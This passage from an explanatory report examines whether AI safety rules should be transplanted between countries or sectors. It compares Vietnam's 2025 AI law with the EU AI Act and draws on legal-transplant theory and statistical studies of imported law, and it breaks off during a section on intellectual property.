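# Should AI safety rules written for one sector or country be transplanted elsewhere?

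## What it means to transplant an AI safety rule

Since 1 March 2026, companies in Vietnam have had to check a high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) system against legal requirements before putting it into service. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), an English translation of the country's first stand-alone AI statute, calls this check a "conformity assessment". The European Union (EU) had already included a duty of the same name in its AI Act of 2024, and JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* (2026) reported that the Vietnamese law largely mirrors the European one. Some definitions match almost word for word. In both laws, a *provider* is the party that markets an AI system, or first brings it into use, under its own name or trademark, and a *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes.

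A transplant is a rule that a government takes from one country or sector, the *source*, and puts into force in another, the *host*. The Scottish scholar Alan Watson coined the term in comparative law in the 1970s. Rules can move between countries, as when Vietnam borrowed conformity assessment from the EU, or between sectors, as when a hospital regulator adopts a practice from aviation. Some rules do both. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, traces conformity assessment to EU product safety law for goods such as toys and lifts, so the EU had brought the procedure in from another field before Vietnam borrowed it.

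MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* suggests that Vietnam wanted a formal law to give investors some predictability and to help its standing as a trading partner of the EU. Time probably mattered too. The National Assembly passed 34 laws on the same day in December 2025, and a legislature working at that pace has good reason to start from an existing text.

### Copying, adaptation and recognition

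A country or sector that transplants a rule can copy the text with little change or adapt it to its own law, institutions or technology. Most transplants do some of both. Vietnam nearly copied the EU's definition of a provider, which treats the firm that builds a system and the firm that markets it as one kind of party. But Vietnam also added a separate category, the *developer*, for those with direct control over technical methods, training data or model parameters. MediaLaws links this distinction to the structure of Vietnamese business, where one branch of a corporate group may build a system that another branch uses.

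A host can instead choose recognition, which means accepting another regulator's decision, such as an approval, without copying the rule behind it. If Vietnam had done this, its authorities would accept a European certificate without running their own assessment. The host doesn't have to build a test, but it depends on the other regulator's competence and judgment of what risk is acceptable.

The EU applies a related idea between sectors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, lets the European Commission (the EU's executive) limit particular AI Act duties for a product if that product's safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must name the products and duties concerned, and the level of protection must not fall.

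### The parts of a rule

A safety rule can be divided into five parts. The *scope definition* sets what the rule covers. The *threshold* is the level of risk, size or computing power at which a duty begins. The *duty* is what the regulated party must do, the *test* is how to check whether it has done so, and the *enforcing body* is the authority that acts if it has not. The European and Vietnamese rules on high-risk systems have very similar duties and tests, but their scope definitions, thresholds and enforcing bodies are much less alike.

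| Part | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope definition | Uses in eight listed areas, plus AI in products under named EU safety laws | Systems capable of significant damage to life, health, rights, public or national interests, or national security; the Prime Minister sets the list |
| Threshold | In some circumstances a listed system drops out if its provider finds no significant risk of harm | "Significant damage", with criteria on impact, sector and number of users |
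| Duty | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, security | Risk management, data quality "within technical capabilities", documentation, logs, human supervision |
| Test | Conformity assessment, with European technical standards as the expected yardstick | Conformity assessment, with technical standards where they exist |
| Enforcing body | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | The Ministry of Science and Technology receives notifications; state authorities inspect |

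Even the duty did not transfer in full. Article 14 of the Vietnamese law, which lists what providers of high-risk systems must do, has no separate accuracy requirement, although another article makes everyone in the chain responsible for reliability.

The scope definition changed most. EU legislators wrote their list of high-risk uses into annexes of the Act, while Vietnam left its list to the Prime Minister. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this could let Vietnam adapt faster to new risks. MediaLaws sees a drawback in the same choice. It counts 17 of 35 articles that leave details to later government rules, and warns that officials could interpret the law's undefined terms broadly. Both points are fair, and the statute alone doesn't show which will matter more.

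As Kaminski and Selbst explain, EU providers may assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, and Vietnam's Article 13 requires an outside body to assess systems on a special list. MediaLaws may therefore overstate the contrast when it describes Vietnam as bypassing the outside assessments that the EU requires for many high-risk systems.

A threshold can be transplanted without most of the rule around it, so the same number in two laws is weak evidence that they require the same thing. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. It places extra duties on systems whose training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used the same number to trigger reports to the federal government.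 The Korean rule differs in that a model must also meet further criteria, including representing the state of the art, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. Its duties also differ, and those described by Cooley (2026), another law firm, include a risk management plan and user protection over the system's whole life.

### Success and rejection

Whether a transplant has worked depends on what one measures, and four measures need to stay apart.

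1. *Enacted*: the host has put the rule into force.
2. *Followed*: the companies or agencies that the rule binds do what it requires.
3. *Enforced*: an authority looks for breaches and acts on them.
4. *Reduces harm*: people suffer less injury, loss or unfair treatment than they would have without the rule.

The statute book is enough to establish the first. The second requires evidence of conduct, and the third requires a record of inspections, orders and fines. The fourth is by far the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened if the host had never borrowed the rule.

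A firm can follow a safety rule without making anyone safer. Kaminski and Selbst give an example from the AI Act, under which a provider can sometimes escape the high-risk duties if its system plays only a minor part in a human's decision. This gives firms a reason to add a human reviewer. The reviewer may assess the system's output carefully or simply approve it, and the firm complies either way.

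Rejection, the failure of a borrowed rule, takes three forms. The host may repeal the rule. It may keep the rule on the books while companies ignore it and authorities do not enforce it. Or companies may comply, and authorities may even impose penalties, but the rule may serve a different purpose from the one it had in the source. The third form is the easiest to miss because enactment, compliance and enforcement can all appear successful. MediaLaws raises this possibility for Vietnam, where a priority on security and administrative control could gradually displace the law's stated human-centred principles. This is a forecast about a law that is only a few months old, and nobody has yet observed such a shift. A government may also be content with a rule it has turned to another purpose, so a failed transplant is not necessarily a failure of the government's policy.

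### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, directly binds companies and authorities in all 27 member states. It aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI in the common market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems come next and carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The third level covers limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, whose providers mainly must be transparent with users. The Act leaves the remaining systems largely unregulated.

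A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by EU safety legislation, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Legal writers often call this second kind of system stand-alone.

Most duties fall on providers. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. The system also needs a conformity assessment before sale, which the provider carries out itself for most Annex III uses. Systems that identify or categorise people by their bodies need an outside assessor unless the provider has followed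 published standards, and AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure in that product's safety law.

The Act's requirements are broad. An engineer can do little with a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy until somebody specifies a metric. That is left to technical standards, which two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the Commission's request. A provider that conforms to an official standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a softer body of standards.

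The EU AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, so after ChatGPT was released, lawmakers had to add rules for models with no single purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have duties regardless of which system the model is used in, and the AI Office oversees these providers centrally.

Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of many other duties, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for misleading an authority. A person harmed by an AI system can complain to an authority but cannot sue under the Act.

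Much of what the EU's AI Act depends on lies outside its text. The Act protects "fundamental rights" without listing them, because the EU has a Charter and courts that interpret it. It also relies on existing product safety authorities and accredited assessors. A legislature elsewhere that copies the articles gets none of these, so it is easy to see why Kaminski and Selbst warn that the Act is not well designed for export. They base this warning on the Act's design, and only the experience of jurisdictions that adopt its rules can test it.

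### The timetable

EU legislators staggered the Act's start and then, in 2026, postponed its central part. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the regulation itself give these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
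| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins for rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

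The stand-alone duties had been due on 2 August 2026 and the product duties a year later. In the amending regulation, the European Union gave late standards and late national preparations as reasons for the delay. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

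Vietnam's conformity assessment came into force 21 months before the European original will apply to stand-alone systems. Vietnamese law gives systems already in operation 12 to 18 months to comply, but even the longer period ends in September 2027, before the EU's date. Europe is still writing the standards for the assessment Vietnam borrowed, and Vietnam had no European record of compliance, enforcement or reduced harm to consult. Any country that copies the EU's high-risk duties before December 2027 will also lack such a record.

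### How EU rules reach other countries

Foreign legislatures can copy EU rules, but those rules can also gain influence abroad in other ways. In *EU AI Act*, the independent scholar Greenleaf separates four channels of influence that people often lump together as "the Brussels effect".

*Extraterritorial application* means that EU law itself binds someone outside the EU. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, as Cooley notes. *Legislative emulation* means that another country's legislature follows the EU text to a significant extent; Greenleaf cites Chile as well as Vietnam. *Corporate adoption* means that companies voluntarily apply EU rules to their operations elsewhere. The last channel is *international agreements and standards*, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention or the International Organization for Standardization's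 technical standards, which countries may later write into their own law.

Corporate adoption is the *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules outside the EU though no law there requires it. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term, mainly meant this effect, and she attributed it to the pull of the European market. The *de jure* Brussels effect occurs when other countries pass laws that follow EU rules. Greenleaf uses "de jure" more broadly to include extraterritorial application, since the law compels companies there too. But extraterritorial application is not a transplant, because no host country has enacted the rule.

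The effect of one channel can be mistaken for that of another. Suppose a software firm in Hanoi sells a recruitment tool in Vietnam and Germany, and keeps careful records of how it tested the tool. It may keep them because of Vietnam's law, because the AI Act will bind it directly in Germany, or because a large European customer expects them. On the second measure, the Vietnamese rule looks like a success in all three cases, though in two of them the firm would have kept the same records without it. Firms that sell only in the host country give a cleaner test of the rule's own effect.

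## What legal theory predicts about borrowed rules

The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that laws should fit the people they govern so closely that it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another. He had in mind climate, soil, trade, religion and customs as well as the form of government. Four positions from the late twentieth century still frame the debate over borrowed rules, and they differ on how much of a rule carries over when it is transplanted.

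### Borrowing as the normal way law changes

Alan Watson took the view furthest from Montesquieu's. In *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974, Watson (1993) argued that lawmakers mostly copy laws from other societies rather than developing them from their own. His examples range from an ancient Near Eastern rule about goring oxen to the English law of New Zealand. He traced one set of rules on married couples' property from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and from there to other western American states. These societies had little in common, so Watson took the spread of the rules as evidence against any close tie between law and society.

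Watson's largest example is the spread of Roman law through western Europe, many centuries after Rome fell. Lawyers in different countries changed what they borrowed, but often in much the same way, so historians can speak of a common European law. Watson even traced the order of topics in modern civil codes to a second-century Roman textbook.

Watson argued that lawmakers copy foreign rules because writing new ones takes time and thought. Borrowing, as he put it, "saves them from thinking". Lawyers also like to argue from authority, and an admired foreign text gives them one to cite. Watson accepted that the copied rules might not serve society at large, or even its ruling elite.

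This theory would predict Vietnam's near-copy of European definitions in a year-end rush of legislation. But Watson was explaining why legislatures enact borrowed rules, and he deliberately set aside how the rules work afterwards. His evidence also comes largely from private law, such as contract and property. *Legal Irritants* (1998), by the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, cites work by William Ewald on the American Revolution that roughly confirms Watson for private law but contradicts him for public law, which politics transformed. AI safety rules are mostly public law, so the easy spread of Roman sales law is a poor guide to how they will fare.

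### The carburettor and the kidney

Otto Kahn-Freund, a professor of comparative law at Oxford, used the image of a transplant in a lecture in June 1973, shortly before Watson's book came out. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), he asked when a law reformer can safely use a foreign model. He placed legal rules on a scale between two kinds of transfer. At one end is moving a carburettor (the part that mixes fuel and air in older engines) from one car to another, which only requires fitting it properly. At the other is a kidney transplant, where the surgeon has to consider whether the new body will reject the organ.

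International rules on a shipowner's liability are fairly easy to transplant, but trial by jury is much more likely to be rejected. French and German liberals brought jury trial from England in the nineteenth century, and the legal profession hated it because it disturbed the usual division of power between judges and advocates. Germany replaced it with mixed panels of judges and lay people in 1924, and France did the same in two steps by 1941.

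Kahn-Freund placed rules on this scale by reweighting the factors on Montesquieu's list. He gave climate and custom less weight because industrial countries had come to resemble each other in how people worked, lived and spent their money, and he gave politics more. He pointed to the differences between dictatorships and democracies, and between presidential and parliamentary government, but above all to organised interests such as unions, business groups and churches. A reformer should ask whether a foreign rule depends on a distribution of power that the host does not share.

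Divorce law is a good test of Montesquieu's view, which implies that it should be among the hardest kinds of law to transplant. Yet England took even details of its 1969 divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand. Neighbouring Ireland kept a constitutional ban on divorce, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy.

Kahn-Freund's fullest example is Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971. Its system of union registration drew partly on Australia's, where a union had to register to take full part in arbitration. Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, so registration had lost its purpose. The idea of treating a collective agreement as a contract came from the United States. American agreements were formal documents for a single plant, whereas British ones were often resolutions of a standing committee in a continuous negotiation. The Act also followed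 American law in letting a court decide whether a strike threatened the national economy. Kahn-Freund objected that in a parliamentary system ministers should make that decision and answer to Parliament for it.

He correctly expected the Act to fail, and Parliament repealed it in 1974. But British unions would probably have fought the same restrictions if they had originated in Britain. The episode is better evidence that powerful groups can defeat a rule than that this one failed because it was foreign.

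Kahn-Freund's labour law examples are also relevant to which parts of a safety rule can be transplanted. He thought standards that protect individual workers, including health and safety standards, transfer fairly easily, while rules on strikes and bargaining do not. The International Labour Organization's conventions fit this view. Their terms on the freedom to form a union are strict, but governments are to promote bargaining by "measures appropriate to national conditions".

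Even a rule that transfers easily can lose its strongest part. Britain borrowed protection against unfair dismissal from German law but weakened it. A German court could give a worker the job back, while a British tribunal could award only money, because English lawyers held to an old doctrine that nobody can force an employment contract on an unwilling party. Similarly, a country could copy all the duties in an AI law but leave out the power to order a system off the market because local judges find that power alien.

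### Whether the meaning travels

Kahn-Freund noticed that the same words can mean different things in two countries. Britain's Race Relations Act of 1968 borrowed the phrase "national origins" from American civil rights law, and he thought it might mean something else in a country without America's long history of immigration. Pierre Legrand thinks this always happens, and argues in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article, that legal transplants are impossible.

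Legrand argues that a rule consists of words and the meaning people give them. Some of that meaning is in the text, but much of it comes from the people who apply the rule, whose language, education and history shape their reading in ways they may not notice. When a legislature copies a foreign statute, it therefore gets the words, and its own lawyers supply the meaning. On this view, copying creates a second rule with the same words and a different meaning, rather than moving the original.

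His main example is *O'Reilly v Mackman*, a 1982 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The judges held that a person with a public-law complaint against an authority must use a special procedure, the application for judicial review, instead of an ordinary lawsuit. The sharp distinction between public and private cases was a French idea, and in nineteenth-century France it had suited courts that led their own inquiries and judges with inside knowledge of administration. England had neither, and the distinction caused long uncertainty over which procedure to use and what the judge's role should be.

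The case shows a borrowed distinction causing trouble, but it does not show that every transfer must. When Legrand applies his argument to Watson's Roman examples, he concedes that he is doing so before any empirical demonstration. Teubner raises the obvious difficulty that many institutions have moved quickly and smoothly between Western societies.

Watson replied in a 2000 talk at Maastricht, which he later turned into a chapter. He said he grew tomato plants in trays and sold them when they were about six centimetres tall. The buyer puts one in a yard with different soil, fertiliser and sun, where it may flourish or wither. Watson supposed that Legrand would have to say it was no longer the same plant.

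Watson's second reply is stronger. Legrand had cited the critic Walter Benjamin's remark that the German word *Brot* means something different from the French *pain*, though both translate as "bread". Watson answered that *pain* also means different things to a poor village housewife and a rich Parisian businessman. A ban on cocaine likewise means different things to a street dealer, a recreational user and the police, so if every difference in meaning makes a different rule, no country has a single law on cocaine.

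Much of this quarrel is about the word "transplant". Watson and Legrand both accept that texts cross borders, and Watson had long held that a rule is not the same once it is in another country. He thought that he and Legrand were largely arguing about different things. Legrand uses the word only for a case in which text and meaning move together, which his account of meaning makes impossible. On that account, a rule could not remain the same even in its own country, since he says that interpretation varies with time as well as place. In the ordinary sense of the word, Vietnam has transplanted conformity assessment, however its officials interpret it.

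Watson and Legrand disagree about more than definitions. Watson thought that a shared text may bring the legal thinking of two countries closer together, while Legrand expects lawyers in each country to interpret the text according to the habits of their own legal culture. One could test these predictions by comparing decisions on the same borrowed article over several decades, but neither man did so.

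A legislator can also accept Legrand's warning that a copied rule may not keep its meaning in a new country, without accepting his conclusion that legal transplants are impossible. A country that copies the AI Act's demand for "appropriate" accuracy will have to decide what the word means for itself or keep following the EU's interpretation.

### The borrowed rule as an irritant

Teubner thought the transplant metaphor was misleading for another reason. It suggests that a borrowed rule either fails or works as it did before. He proposed the term *legal irritant* for a rule that sets off unforeseen changes in the host's law. Lawyers rework the rule to fit their own way of reasoning, and the people it governs react for their own reasons. Each side's changes then disturb the other, so both the rule and its surroundings end up different.

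Teubner developed this argument using the example of good faith. A 1993 European directive made a term in a consumer contract unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it heavily disadvantaged the consumer. Britain adopted this rule in 1994. British judges had called a duty of good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties" only two years earlier, in *Walford v Miles*.

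In Germany, "good faith" had almost a century of case law behind it. Courts had used it to add duties to contracts (such as sharing information), to stop people from abusing their rights, and to rewrite bargains after drastic changes in circumstances. Professors then sorted the decisions into a dense system. Teubner linked this to the German economy, in which firms kept long relationships with their banks, suppliers and workers, and business associations coordinated whole markets. People in such close relationships need protection against a breach of trust, and good faith provided it.

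Teubner described British firms as working with short-term finance, sharp competition and strong managers, conditions that would give a duty to cooperate little support. He predicted that British judges would develop good faith case by case, through familiar relationships such as landlord and tenant, and that its purpose would change from supporting cooperation to restraining powerful firms. If so, a directive meant to make European contract law more uniform would have created a new difference.

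Standard contracts show the contrast. In a 1983 case about a seed company, the House of Lords treated the whole trade's use of similar clauses as a point against the clause limiting the company's liability. Under German good faith rules, it made no difference whether a single firm or a trade association had drafted the terms. The 1983 case came a decade before the directive, so it shows the law that good faith would enter, but not how good faith affected it. Most of Teubner's argument is a forecast, and he called parts of it a guess.

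Teubner also amended Kahn-Freund's scale. A rule is *loosely coupled* to society if lawyers can change it with little effect on anyone else, and *tightly coupled* if some other field depends on it and helps to shape it. Kahn-Freund had looked for such ties mainly in politics, which Teubner attributed to the Cold War. Teubner thought ties to the economy, technology, health or science could hold a rule in place just as firmly.

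The two theories differ on technical safety duties. Judging by Kahn-Freund's labour examples, a duty to test a product should transfer fairly easily, because no organised group's power depends on it. On Teubner's account, the same duty may be tightly coupled to how engineers work and the tools they have, so a host could welcome the rule politically and still see no change in its laboratories.

### Three ways a transfer fails

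Political scientists study the same problem under the name *policy transfer*, which covers programmes and institutions as well as laws. David Dolowitz and David Marsh, in *Learning from Abroad* (2000), name three causes of failure. In an *uninformed* transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its original setting. In an *incomplete* transfer, the borrower leaves out something that made the policy succeed there. In an *inappropriate* transfer, the borrower gives too little attention to economic, social and political differences between the two places.

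The Industrial Relations Act was an incomplete transplant because it borrowed registration without arbitration, and an inappropriate one because it gave a court a decision that had belonged to a minister. Vietnam's conformity assessment risks being uninformed, because its legislators had no European record to learn from.

These categories suggest different remedies. A poorly informed government can wait, or send people to see how the rule works where it is already in use. One that has left out a supporting institution can build it or find a substitute. A host that is too different from the rule's original setting has to change the rule or do without it. The categories are less useful for prediction, because almost any failed policy lacked something, and an analyst who already knows the outcome will find it. Statistical work on the *transplant effect*, the finding that imported law works less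 well where it was neither adapted nor familiar, avoids some of this hindsight.

### The general case for and against borrowing

Watson makes the simplest argument for borrowing rules, which is that it saves drafting. This helps more with AI than with most subjects, because few ministries have lawyers who understand machine learning. But the saving ends once the law passes. Inspectors, laboratories and guidance cost as much under a copied statute as under an original one, and perhaps more if nobody in the country can explain why the copied text was written as it was.

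A company that sells in ten countries gains from a single set of duties because it can write one technical file and use it in all ten. Kahn-Freund thought that foreign models rarely caused trouble when the aim was international uniformity, as with the carriage of goods by sea. But he recorded an exception in Britain's refusal to join the Geneva conventions on cheques and bills of exchange in 1930 and 1931, partly because its lawyers wanted to keep their own successful code from 1882. Countries with no AI law have no such code to defend, so uniform rules may be easier to agree on now than in twenty years. But even small changes by host countries, such as a new category of regulated party or a new form, can force the company to write a separate file for each country.

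Rules in aviation and medicine often follow deaths, and borrowing them also lets a regulator use those lessons before similar deaths happen in its own field. This is probably the best reason to borrow, but it applies only if the source has a track record. It therefore favours old rules from other sectors over new ones from other countries' AI laws, even though the AI laws look more relevant.

The opposing argument concerns consent. A safety rule settles how much risk people will bear and who pays to reduce it, and the borrowing country's citizens had no say in the original rule. Their parliament can repair this by debating and amending the rule, but it repairs much less if it rushes the text through to please a trading partner. The problem returns whenever the original rule changes. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in July 2026, countries that had copied them had to choose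 between following a decision they took no part in and enforcing the duties before the EU did.

Borrowing also reduces the variety of rules that researchers can compare. If ten countries all adopt the same kind of oversight instead of trying ten different kinds, nobody learns whether another rule would have worked better, and countries stop producing the lessons that make borrowing attractive.

Copying a rule also copies its mistakes. Suppose the standard test for a recruitment tool fails to detect one kind of unfair rejection. A different test in another country might catch it, but if every regulator runs the same test, the tool passes everywhere and each approval seems to confirm the others. This risk is most serious for tests and thresholds, where experts are still guessing. It matters little for the layout of an incident report, for example, where uniformity is useful and errors are easy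 to correct.

### A worked example: human oversight where courts are weak

All four legal theories rest mainly on cases their authors chose. *Why Legal Transplants?* criticises this literature for treating power superficially and urges law and society researchers to use empirical methods. A first step is to say what each theory predicts for a single rule and what evidence would count against the theory.

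The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand and override their output and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Suppose a country copies both rules, but its courts take years to decide a case, have no technical experts and seldom rule against large companies. A bank there uses an AI system to score loan applications, and a loan officer reviews every score.

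| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The legislature copies the duty almost word for word, and the state of the courts makes little difference to that choice | Countries with weak courts usually write their own oversight rules, or leave the duty out because they cannot enforce it |
| Kahn-Freund | Banks buy systems with an override button, but officials do not punish a powerful bank for sham reviews unless an organised group presses them to | Officials regularly punish powerful banks for sham reviews with no such group behind them |
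| Legrand | Officials read "oversight" in the light of local ideas about authority, perhaps as a superior's signature | Inspectors from the source and the host, judging the same files, agree with each other as often as with their own colleagues |
| Teubner | The duty sets off changes that nobody planned, in the law and inside the banks | After several years the duty works as it does in the source, with no notable side effects |

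Weak courts matter most for Kahn-Freund's prediction. If judges can't rule against a bank, the bank decides what counts as adequate review, and the loan officer works for the bank. Kahn-Freund also thought that rejection was the greatest danger when a government uses foreign law to produce social change at home, and a rule that lets a junior employee overrule an expensive system may be an attempt at such change. Consumer groups, a bank workers' union or a central bank that fears bad loans could each put pressure on banks where the courts do not.

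Researchers could test Legrand's prediction fairly easily by giving inspectors in both countries the same fifty loan files and asking which ones show real oversight. If the two groups agreed, Legrand could still object, since he warns that two legal cultures may reach the same answer through different reasoning. He may be right, but a regulator who wants fewer wrongful refusals can accept that difference.

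The side effects that Teubner expects might begin with the record the duty creates of which loan officer approved each decision. Where customers can't realistically take a bank to court, managers may use this record mainly to blame the officer when a loan goes bad. Officers who see this happen will stop overriding the system, because nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with it. The bank has then fully complied with the rule but ended up with less human judgment than before. Teubner also allows that a borrowed rule may meet with "cool indifference" if there is nothing in the host for it to act on. This makes his theory harder to refute than the example suggests, because only a smooth transfer would clearly count against it.

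A researcher in the host country would need to know how often loan officers override the score, whether their overrides are right, and whom the bank or the regulator punishes after a mistake. The researcher would need the same information from EU banks, because loan officers there may also approve whatever the system recommends. If they do, transplanting the rule did not cause the failure.

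## Statistical studies of countries that imported their law

Economists have asked whether countries that imported their law ended up with worse courts and lower incomes than countries that developed their own. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) compared 49 countries and found that imported law worked less well where it was neither adapted to local conditions nor familiar, a pattern they called the transplant effect.

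Berkowitz and colleagues were responding to economists led by Rafael La Porta, who had studied the same 49 countries. La Porta's group sorted the countries into English, French, German and Scandinavian legal families and found that those with English common law gave investors the best protection. Some readers took this as advice to import common law. Berkowitz and colleagues thought that how a country adopted foreign law mattered more than which law it chose.

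### How the study sorted countries

The authors called ten countries *origins* because these had built their legal order mainly at home. They classed each of the other 39 as a *receptive* transplant if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, and as an *unreceptive* transplant if neither was true.

| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
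| Origins (10) | Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| Receptive: adapted (4) | Argentina, Chile, Israel, Japan |
| Receptive: familiar (5) | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand |
| Receptive: both (2) | Italy, Netherlands |
| Unreceptive (28) | Brazil, Colombia, India, Nigeria, Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and 21 others |

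A country could adapt a foreign law without changing much of its text, but it had to make an informed choice. Japan spent decades comparing foreign models, drafted codes along French lines, switched to German law and left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped the rule that a new corporation needed state approval, apparently without considering the effect, and brought the rule back decades later when it copied Chile.

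The outcome was *legality*, meaning how well legal institutions work in practice. The authors combined five survey scores from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten, for the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, the low risk of the government seizing property, and the low risk of it breaking contracts. The scores were so closely correlated that a single weighted sum captured 85 percent of their variation. That sum ranged from 8.5 to 21.9 across the 49 countries, with a standard deviation of 4.3.

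### The two equations

The authors started with six variables for each outcome and removed those without a statistically significant effect, one at a time. For legality, this left:

Legality = 16.73 − 3.02 (if an unreceptive transplant) − 2.06 (if in the French family) + 4.27 (if an OECD member)

Receptive transplants did not differ detectably from origin countries, so the equation treats the two groups alike. Unreceptive transplants scored about 3 points, or 0.7 standard deviations, lower than those groups. The equation accounts for 74 percent of the variation in scores between countries.

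The second equation predicts the natural logarithm of national income per person in 1994:

Log income = 2.93 + 0.33 × legality + 0.65 (if in the French or German family)

The transplant variable drops out of this equation because the study found no income gap between unreceptive transplants and other countries with the same legality. There would be a gap if a poorly received legal code also made a country poorer in some way unrelated to its courts or corruption. The code therefore affects income by lowering legality. Multiplying the 3.02-point difference in legality by 0.33 gives about 1 on the logarithmic scale, or an income roughly 63 percent lower. The study calculated that a receptive transplant would have raised Colombia's income per person from $1,400 to about $3,785. It concluded that governments should not expect legal reform to raise incomes directly or soon, because institutions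 have to improve first.

This calculation assumes that good institutions make countries rich. But rich countries can also afford better courts, and the experts who score countries may rate rich ones generously. Legality and income had a correlation of 0.91, and the equations can't show how much of it comes from legality raising income and how much from income raising legality scores.

### How well the result holds up

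The sample is small, at 49 countries, and whether a country counts as an unreceptive transplant closely tracks whether it was outside the OECD. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994 (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey), and only three of the other 21 countries did not (Argentina, Chile and Israel). The regression depends heavily on these seven exceptions to separate the transplant effect from other differences between OECD members and non-members. The paper suggests that poor reception may itself have kept countries out of the OECD, in which case the figure of 3.02 understates the full effect.

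Classifying the United States as an origin country is questionable, since its courts began with English common law. Berkowitz and colleagues recoded it as a receptive transplant, along with Finland and Norway, and got the same result. That was almost certain to happen, because their final equation already treats origins and receptive transplants alike. Moving countries between the receptive and unreceptive groups is a more informative test. When Berkowitz and colleagues counted Mexico, Portugal and Spain as half of each, the effect grew slightly, to 3.47 points. With a different set of legality scores from 1997 and 1998, the effect rose from 70 to 87 percent of a standard deviation.

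Other codings are also disputable. Greece and Argentina both drew on several foreign sources, in Greece's case French, German and Austrian law, but only Argentina was coded as having adapted what it imported. Anyone coding these histories around 2000 also knew which countries had good courts, which could have influenced close decisions.

More seriously, the study has no variable for colonial rule, so some of the transplant effect may come from how colonisers treated different territories. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as familiar with English law because settlers brought it with them while violently taking power from indigenous peoples. Those settlers also brought money, schooling and political rights. Colonial governments imposed foreign law on India, Kenya and Indonesia, along with much else that could have damaged later institutions. Comparing only former Spanish colonies would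 reduce this problem, but it would leave only Argentina and Chile as receptive countries.

Even a sound estimate would not transfer directly to AI rules. Berkowitz and colleagues studied whole legal orders, including contract, property and criminal law, which countries received between 1769 and 1945. An AI statute enters an existing legal system and will do little to change its courts. The study classifies South Korea as unreceptive because Japan imposed its codes under colonial rule, but that history is almost no help in predicting how an AI law from South Korea's own parliament will work. For a single new statute, legality is better understood as a starting condition.

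In the study, unreceptive transplants had laws on paper about as protective as those of the origin countries. They averaged 2.9 on an index of shareholder rights, against 3.0 for origin countries, and 2.6 on creditor rights, against 2.0. Neither difference was statistically significant. Their weak institutions were not a result of weaker texts, so a close match between a country's AI law and the EU's is poor evidence that the law will work.

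### Intellectual property: one subject, several causes

Intellectual property law is closer to the AI case because countries borrowed rules on a single subject, often from a powerful trading partner. Morin and Gold, in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, followed 121 developing countries from 1995 to 2008. They scored each country yearly, from 0 to 9, on how far it had adopted American rules that went beyond TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Honduras, for example, protected copyright for 75 years when TRIPS required 50, and Vietnam allowed patents on new uses of known medicines.

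These rules mostly benefited foreign owners, so the authors wanted to know why developing countries accepted them. They tested several explanations together, comparing each country with itself over time:

- *Threats*: the United States put the country on a priority watch list or reviewed its trade preferences.
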